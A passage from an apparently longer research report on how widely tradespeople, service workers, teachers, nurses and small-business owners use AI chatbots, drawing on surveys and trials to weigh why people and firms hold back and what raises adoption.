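In these sectors, a much larger share of workers than of firms use AI. Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, reports that 33% of retail employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025. The gap is partly because a chain with thousands of shop assistants counts as one firm in the Census figures. Some employees also use AI that their company doesn't provide. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, describe Gene Walinski, who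 works in the electrical department of a Florida store. About once an hour, he asks an AI assistant on his own phone about products he doesn't know well. Home Depot didn't ask him to do this and hasn't tried to stop him.

### The office and the building site

Most of the growth in construction seems to have come from people who don't work in the trades. Bick and colleagues found that use across the whole industry rose by about 9 points between the two years in the table, while use in construction occupations hardly changed. Suppose that 60% of the industry's workers are in those occupations. The rate among the other 40%, such as managers, estimators and office staff, would have been:

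(35.0 − 0.6 × 33.5) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 37% in the first year

(43.9 − 0.6 × 33.4) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 60% in the second year

The exact figures depend on the assumed 60% and on noisy data, but leaving out the odd first quarter gives much the same result.

The divide seems similar in restaurants, where food preparation supervisors are more than twice as likely to use AI as fast food and counter workers. Across all industries, Kemp reports that 69% of leaders used AI at work in late 2025, compared with 55% of managers and 40% of employees who don't manage anyone.

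In a very small firm, the same person often does both the manual work and the office work. An electrician with two employees may spend the day wiring a kitchen and the evening writing quotes. *Smart tools in skilled hands* (Bayles, 2025), an article in a plumbing trade magazine, describes a conference where plumbers, heating technicians and business owners discussed how they used AI, including for emails to clients. According to Kiplinger's *Blue Collar Workers Add AI to Their Toolboxes*, many home service contractors have tried AI, especially as it becomes part of popular software for their trade. Owners may use such software for scheduling or phone calls without thinking of it as AI.

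Kiplinger also describes a growing number of painters, cleaners, plumbers and landscapers who use AI regularly. This is compatible with the survey's low rates, because a low rate in a large occupation can still mean many users. The United States has more than two million janitors and building cleaners, so 13.8% of them is around 300,000 people.

AI seems to be more popular for some kinds of paperwork than for others. Among people in any occupation who obtain formal documents or authorisation, which could include building permits, 45.5% regularly use AI for that task. Only 10.7% of people who estimate project or operating costs regularly use it for those estimates. A chatbot can lay out a plumber's quote, but the price depends on the firm's wages, its supplier's prices and the condition of the pipes behind the wall.

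Polls by companies that sell software to the trades give much higher figures. In *What the Trades Are Really Saying About AI Adoption in 2025*, BuildOps, which sells to commercial contractors, reported that 78% of 606 contractors in the United States and Canada were using or testing AI tools. Some of those testing a tool may never use it on a real job. Housecall Pro (2025), which sells to home service businesses, surveyed more than 400 owners and claimed that "the trades are leading AI", which is hard to believe given the bank and survey data. Both companies polled people who run or represent businesses, so their results are weak evidence of how many employees use AI on site.

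### What tradespeople use it for on the job

The best-known example is Oak Creek Plumbing & Remodeling, a firm near Milwaukee whose roughly 20 plumbers carry tablets with ChatGPT. *Your plumber has a new favorite tool* (Mena) reports that they use it for invoices, proposals, and ideas on difficult repairs. A plumber can photograph a broken water heater and ask what might be wrong. The company's president told NBC Palm Springs' *Plumbers, Electricians, and Technicians Turn to ChatGPT and AI Tools* (2025) that some older plumbers had learned to ask good questions and were amazed by some of the answers. Two news outlets covered this firm, but it is only one case, and its president has some reason to speak well of the tablets because he paid for them.

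Other trades use photos in the same way. PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* describes a car technician who photographs an error code before picking up a wrench, and an industrial mechanic who photographs an overheating bearing and gets a probable cause.

The hot bearing is harder to diagnose than the error code. The manufacturer's manual gives each code a fixed meaning, so the language model only has to read the code and identify the machine's make and model. A bearing can run hot because it has too little grease, too much grease, a heavy load or a misaligned shaft, and these causes may look the same in a photo. The language model can list them and suggest what to check first, but the mechanic still has to measure the alignment or open the housing.

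These cases show that photo diagnosis is possible, but not how common it is. The closest survey figures differ widely. No respondent regularly used AI to inspect electrical or electronic systems for defects, while 51.8% of people who analyse the performance of systems or equipment regularly used it for that. The second group probably includes many engineers and IT staff, so its figure is a poor guide to use by plumbers and mechanics. The question was about regular use, so the 0% doesn't rule out occasional use, such as a plumber asking ChatGPT about one unusual boiler a month.

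Tradespeople can also ask a chatbot what a building code requires, such as how far a socket must be from a sink. The answer depends on the place and on which edition of the code applies there, so a plausible answer may be correct only for a different town. Tradespeople need to check the local code before relying on the answer. There is little evidence on how many ask chatbots these questions or how many check the answers.

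A foreman could also use a chatbot to translate safety instructions for a crew that speaks several languages. In March 2026, 16% of workers with a high school diploma or less had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information, according to the Census Bureau's survey of workers. That is a rough upper limit. Translating for a crew is likely to be much less common, because many of these workers were probably summarising and not all of them work in trades.

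### Why chat records contain so few tradespeople

Studies of chat records find even less use in manual jobs than surveys do. Collision Repair Mag's *AI Exposure* reports that Anthropic found almost no measurable use of AI in installation and repair jobs. *Who Uses AI?* compares each occupation's share of a platform's users with its share of the workforce. The share of users is more than ten times the share of the workforce for several computing occupations, but less than a twentieth of it for occupations in transport, food preparation and construction.

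These studies underestimate how many tradespeople use AI, because the software that sorts conversations usually has no record of the user's occupation. It would probably file a mechanic's letter to a customer about a late part under business correspondence. The same seems to happen with managers, who made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, although management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

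Workers in construction, transport and food preparation were also under-represented in Anthropic's survey, where people reported their own occupations, so sorting errors aren't the only reason. Another is that a plumber who uses a chatbot is more likely to use ChatGPT or Gemini than Claude.

### Teaching, social work and nursing

Teachers spend most of their day with people but also have a lot to write, and more than half may now use AI. Kemp reports that 56% of employees in American schools used it at work in late 2025, although this includes administrators and other staff. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 70.9% of special education teachers used generative AI for their jobs. Their paperwork is especially heavy because American law requires schools to write an individual education plan for each child who qualifies.

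Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, told O'Brien and Sanders that she scribbles a note to a parent without worrying about how it sounds, then has a chatbot rewrite it in the tone she wants. She says she gets fewer complaints from parents. She also uses it for recommendation letters, since "there's only so many ways to say a kid is really creative". She began with ChatGPT and switched when her school district made Gemini its official tool.

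Bick and colleagues found that the share of community and social service workers, a group that includes social workers, counsellors and clergy, using generative AI for work rose from 25.3% in August 2024 to 50.1% in February 2026. The February figure may be a little high, as the rate was only 30.0% six months earlier. The average over the last three quarters available was 41%, about the same as for all workers. These occupations involve a lot of conversation, but also case notes, referrals, funding applications and newsletters.

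Paperwork has not had the same effect among licensed practical nurses, who provide basic care under registered nurses or doctors. Only about one in ten uses generative AI for work. Among health workers and others who prepare health or medical documents, 14.6% regularly use AI for that task, about half the rate that exposure scores predict. The rate is only 4.2% for evaluating the condition or treatment of patients and clients. Privacy rules may discourage nurses from using AI, as they may medical secretaries, and so may the risk that a mistake in a medical note will harm a patient.

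AI use at work is much higher in healthcare as a whole than in practical nursing because the sector also employs managers, researchers and billing staff. Gallup found that 37% of healthcare employees used AI at work in August 2025, and the share was just over 40% that autumn in Kemp's figures.

### Is the gap with office work closing?

The gap in use between office jobs and other jobs grew between 2023 and late 2025, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Gallup asks employees whether someone could reasonably do their job remotely, even if they go in every day. Most jobs that could be done remotely are office jobs.

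| Kemp's figures from Gallup | Q2 2023 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable jobs, any AI use | 28% | 66% |
| Other jobs, any AI use | 15% | 32% |
| Remote-capable jobs, use at least a few times a week | 13% | 40% |
| Other jobs, use at least a few times a week | 8% | 17% |

The gap in any AI use between workers in remote-capable jobs and those in other jobs grew from 13 to 34 percentage points. Remote-capable workers went from 1.9 to 2.1 times as likely to use AI at all, and from 1.6 to 2.4 times as likely to use it frequently. Use in other jobs more than doubled, but it grew even faster in remote-capable jobs. By late 2025, workers in other jobs were only slightly more likely to use AI than remote-capable workers had been two and a half years earlier.

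This comparison only roughly separates office work from manual work. A receptionist works at a desk but has to be there when visitors arrive, so Gallup probably groups her with cooks and roofers. Gallup also interviews only people who work for an organisation, which leaves out plumbers who run their own businesses.

The gap in daily AI use between technology and retail kept widening in 2026. In late 2025, 31% of technology employees and 10% of retail employees used AI every day. By August 2026, according to Gallup, the share in technology had reached 44%, while no industry outside technology, finance and professional services was above 17%. So the gap between technology and retail had grown from 21 percentage points to at least 27.

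Results from the Real-Time Population Survey are more mixed, though it compares each group with all workers, not just office workers. Construction workers fell further behind the average. Bick and colleagues found that production workers were about 86% as likely as the average worker to use generative AI in both years, although the gap grew slightly, from 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points.

Restaurants and hotels are the main exception. In the last two quarters of 2024, an average of 14.1% of their workers used AI, compared with 32.1% of all workers. In the first two quarters of 2026, Bick and colleagues put the average at 30.0%, compared with 44.3% of all workers. The gap shrank from 18 points to about 14, and restaurant and hotel workers went from 44% as likely as the average worker to use AI to 68% as likely. Nearly all of this catching up happened after the autumn of 2025, when their rate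 was 20.9%. Two high quarters are better evidence than one, but chance or more use by managers could still explain part of the rise.

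## Why do many people and small firms not use them?

Most American adults who don't use chatbots say they aren't interested. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 2,502 non-users in Pew's February 2026 survey how much each of five reasons applied to them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
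| Concerned about how personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

The percentages of non-users citing each major reason add up to 191%, so the average non-user cited nearly two. The list didn't include cost, ethical objections or having no need for a chatbot, so people with those reasons may have chosen "not interested" as the closest answer. This could partly explain why it came first.

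Few non-users expect to start soon. Only 5% think it extremely or very likely that they will use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 16% think it somewhat likely. About two-thirds think it unlikely, including 40% who say "not at all likely", and 12% aren't sure. If everyone who thinks it at least somewhat likely did start, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about 10 points:

0.51 × 20 ≈ 10

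That is about as much as it grew in a typical year between August 2024 and February 2026. For growth to continue at that pace for another year, nearly all of these people would have to start, or some of those who expect not to start would have to do so anyway.

Some people who say they aren't interested can't have thought much about chatbots, since 13% of adults in the same survey had heard nothing at all about them. If none of that 13% uses one, they make up about a quarter of non-users (13 ÷ 51). Pew asked whether people "ever use" chatbots, so other non-users may have tried one and given up. Their lack of interest is better informed, though the model they tried may have been much weaker than current ones.

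### Why small firms hold back

Firms that don't use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to their business. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found this in the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24. The answers came from firms of all sizes, but most American firms are small.

The answer may partly reflect the wording of the Bureau's old question, which asked about producing goods or services. A roofer could correctly say that a chatbot had no part in producing roofs, even if it could have written his price quotes.

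Many owners also seem to change their minds, since use has grown faster than firms' own plans implied. Most new users were presumably in the same line of business a year earlier, so either the tools had improved or the owners had found a use they hadn't thought of. But owners who say the tools are "not relevant" can also be right. A window cleaner who has 40 regular customers and doesn't want more has little to write and no need for a marketing plan.

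Researchers could test how often owners are right to call AI irrelevant to their business by giving a random half of the owners who say this a month of access and some help, then checking how many still use it six months later. Asking more owners for their reasons wouldn't settle this. The British trial of ways to get smaller firms to use AI may provide evidence of this kind.

Cost is probably not the main barrier, judging by JPMorganChase's data on the self-employed. The bank's explanation, a lack of time and skills, is plausible. A self-employed kitchen fitter, for example, has to learn in the evening and has no colleague to ask. A firm this small also has nobody whose job is to find out whether it is allowed to put customers' details into a chatbot.

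Owners' trust may depend on who introduces the tool. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes workshops at a small business centre that introduced an AI planning tool called BizChat. The researchers presented the workshops as business planning sessions, with AI as only one of several tools for drafting a plan. Participants disagreed about whether members of their own community or outside experts should introduce AI. The researchers interviewed only 10 participants, so the study can't show how common either view is.

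### A simple model of starting to use AI

In the Equitable Growth working paper's model, a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the barriers for the task and for the worker. The model also lets the worker's barrier fall with experience.

A made-up example shows why experience matters. Ana and Ben each run a shop and have the same three tasks. The table gives their gains and losses in minutes a week.

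| Task | Time AI would save | Barrier for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing adverts | 60 | 10 |
| Answering customer reviews | 35 | 5 |
| Updating the stock list | 15 | 5 |

Ana's personal barrier is 40 minutes. Starting to use AI for adverts would take her 50 minutes (40 plus 10 specific to adverts) and save her 60, so she starts. Ben's personal barrier is 55 minutes, so starting with adverts would take him 65, more than the 60 he would save, and he doesn't start. Neither would start with reviews, which would take Ana 45 minutes and Ben 60 but save only 35.

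Now suppose that writing adverts with AI teaches Ana enough to cut her personal barrier to 20 minutes. Reviews now take her only 25 minutes with AI, so she uses it for those too. The stock list still isn't worth doing with AI. Ben doesn't use AI at all, although his barrier started only 15 minutes higher than Ana's.

If a friend's advice cut Ben's barrier by 10 minutes, adverts would take him 55 minutes with AI, and he would start using it. If experience then saved him the same 20 minutes, reviews would take him 30 minutes, and he would use AI for the same two tasks as Ana.

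Under this model, a painter may not use AI because it would help them little, and a medical secretary may not because privacy rules make it hard to use. Better AI would help the painter only if it could do something useful for a painting business, while the secretary may need the rules to change.

Whether a worker uses AI for a task seems to depend a great deal on the worker. The task itself explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding each worker's general tendency to use AI raises the share explained to 44%, because some people use it for many of their tasks and others for none. This tendency can reflect an employer's rules as well as personal preference, since even keen staff won't use chatbots for any task if their employer bans them.

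### Does one use lead to others?

To separate learning from enthusiasm, the working paper's researchers looked at the other tasks in each person's job.

Suppose two office managers both answer complaints, but one also writes research reports, which many people do with AI, and the other arranges deliveries, which hardly anyone does with AI. If experience with AI carries over between tasks, the manager who writes reports should be more likely to use it for complaints too. The researchers used other workers' habits to predict how much each person would use AI for the rest of the job, so the person's own enthusiasm did not directly affect the prediction.

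They estimate that a worker's chance of using AI for a given task rises by 5 to 7 percentage points when the share of their other tasks done with AI rises by 10 points. With a similar method, they estimate that using AI at work raises the chance of using it at home by 50 points, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval of about 25 to 76 points).

Learning may explain these results, but there are other possible explanations. An office manager whose employer buys a chatbot for writing reports might also use it to answer complaints simply because it is available. People who write a lot at work may also write more at home. The researchers tried comparing only people in the same narrowly defined occupation, but those people's tasks were too similar for a reliable estimate.

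To show that experience with one task leads people to use language models for others, researchers would have to randomly assign that experience, give everyone the same access to the tools, and track their use for other tasks over several months. A trial with scientists comes fairly close. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a random group of scientific authors received AI feedback once. Within the next twelve months, their use of language models was 5.29% higher than that of the other authors. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 20 to about 21 on the measure of use. The effect is small, but it came from a single experience. However, scientists write for a living, and many had probably used a chatbot before.

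Growth in use at work also fits the learning explanation. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used repeated Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees and found that growth in frequent use since 2024 came mainly from people who had already used AI occasionally. By mid-2025, one in three occasional users was becoming a frequent user. But better models, or employers buying better tools, could have had the same effect.

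### Do people need their employer's encouragement?

Employees are much more likely to use AI often if their employer supports it. *AI in the Workplace* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's February results for organisations that make AI available. Among employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports its use, 78% use it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of other employees. Frequent use is also more common among those who strongly agree that AI fits well with their existing systems (88%) than among those who don't (55%).

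These comparisons don't show that manager support causes AI use, although Gallup calls it the strongest driver of adoption. Managers have more reason to support AI in teams where it is useful, and employees who use it every day have more chances to notice their manager's approval. Makridis, who works for Gallup, found that employees who think their organisation has a clear AI strategy are 27 points more likely to use AI frequently, after adjusting for demographics and other workplace practices. This finding relies on employees' beliefs, and colleagues at the same company may disagree about whether it has a clear strategy.

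Employees who report strong encouragement to use AI are still a minority. In May 2026, 36% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of it. In August, 26% of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

Danish surveys give better evidence because they cover only 11 occupations in which chatbots are clearly useful, such as accounting, teaching and marketing. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces:

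| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, tools or training | About 40% | About 7% |
| Encouragement, a company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Employers that do all three probably also have keener staff, so some of this gap would exist anyway. But the gap among people in similar jobs is so large that encouragement probably accounts for part of it. The 40% also shows that many people start without any help. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also links differences in AI use within and between countries to whether firms encourage it, although differences in workers and types of firm explain an important share too.

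Employer encouragement can't explain why retired people don't use language models. People who work alone have no manager to encourage or forbid chatbot use, and the self-employed may be behind partly because nobody pays for their training or tells them that trying one is part of the job.

### Age, confidence and objections

Young adults use chatbots more than any other age group, but they are the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 14% expected a positive one. Among people aged 65 and over, who are about a third as likely to use chatbots, 35% expected a negative effect and 21% weren't sure.

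Pessimism about AI's effect on society therefore can't explain the age gap in use. A student who thinks AI will do harm can still ask ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem without being inconsistent, because refusing would make the homework harder and have almost no effect on society.

Worry about privacy doesn't always stop people from using chatbots. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, but only 51% don't use chatbots. So at least 20% of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, use them despite expecting this.

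Attitudes may still matter among people of the same age. Asian Americans and people with high incomes are more optimistic about AI than other groups, and they use chatbots more. People who are excited about AI are also more likely to use chatbots for health. Excitement may lead people to use AI, or good experiences with it may make them excited.

Pew's survey can't show whether low confidence stops people from starting to use chatbots, because it asked only users how confident they were. Among users, roughly 45% of those under 30 are extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with roughly 26% of those aged 65 and over. The gap looks wider in Pew's published figures, about three in ten against 6%, because they are shares of all adults, including non-users.

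Age seems to matter even among people who do the same work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed Danish workers in the winter of 2023–24 and found that, within the same occupation, each extra year of age went with a chance of having used ChatGPT that was 1 percentage point lower. ChatGPT was only about a year old then, and the gap may have changed since.

Some people object to AI on principle. Gallup asked employees who had AI tools at work but used them rarely or never what held them back:

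| Reason | Never use AI | Use AI infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness distinguish people who never use AI from infrequent users better than privacy concerns do, because infrequent users worry about privacy nearly as much. These results suggest that Pew missed an important reason by leaving ethics off its list. But a quarter of infrequent users say they are ethically opposed to AI and use it anyway. Some non-users may also cite ethics because it is easier than admitting they never learned how to use AI.

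### What happens when people get information, access or training?

Telling people that AI would save them time doesn't seem to be enough to get them to use it. The 2023–24 Danish survey included a randomised trial in which some workers saw experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on tasks in their jobs. These workers' estimates moved about 15% closer to the experts', and more than half of that change lasted. But two weeks later, they were no more likely than the others to have used ChatGPT.

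Many of the workers already thought ChatGPT would help, but for tasks they believed it could do in half the time, about 50% to 60% still didn't intend to use it. When the researchers asked why, 43% said they needed training and 35% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 10% feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. In the model, the information raised the gain workers expected without making it easier to start.

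People who want training don't always make time for it. Fifty-five percent of participants signed up for a sheet on using ChatGPT in their job, but only 18% eventually clicked on it. Women were more likely than men to say they needed training, but men were more likely to sign up.

Free access has a clearer effect, but many people who get it don't use it much. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms recruited at least two workers for each Microsoft 365 Copilot licence they had, and the licences were assigned at random. In the final two months, only about 37% of workers with a licence used Copilot in any given week, even though it was free to them and built into Word, Outlook and Teams. That share held steady after the early period, when curiosity and some firms' training sessions may have raised it. The tools were less capable then than they are now.

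Use can also grow after people get access. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customer-service staff with an AI assistant used it in 21.5% of their chats on average, though some used it far more than others. Average daily use rose during the trial, which suggests that novelty was not the main attraction.

The best evidence on training in small firms comes from the trial with 515 startups, in which firms that studied how others used AI found more uses for it. But the startups were ambitious and already had AI tools, so the same lessons might be much less useful to a hairdresser who has never opened ChatGPT.
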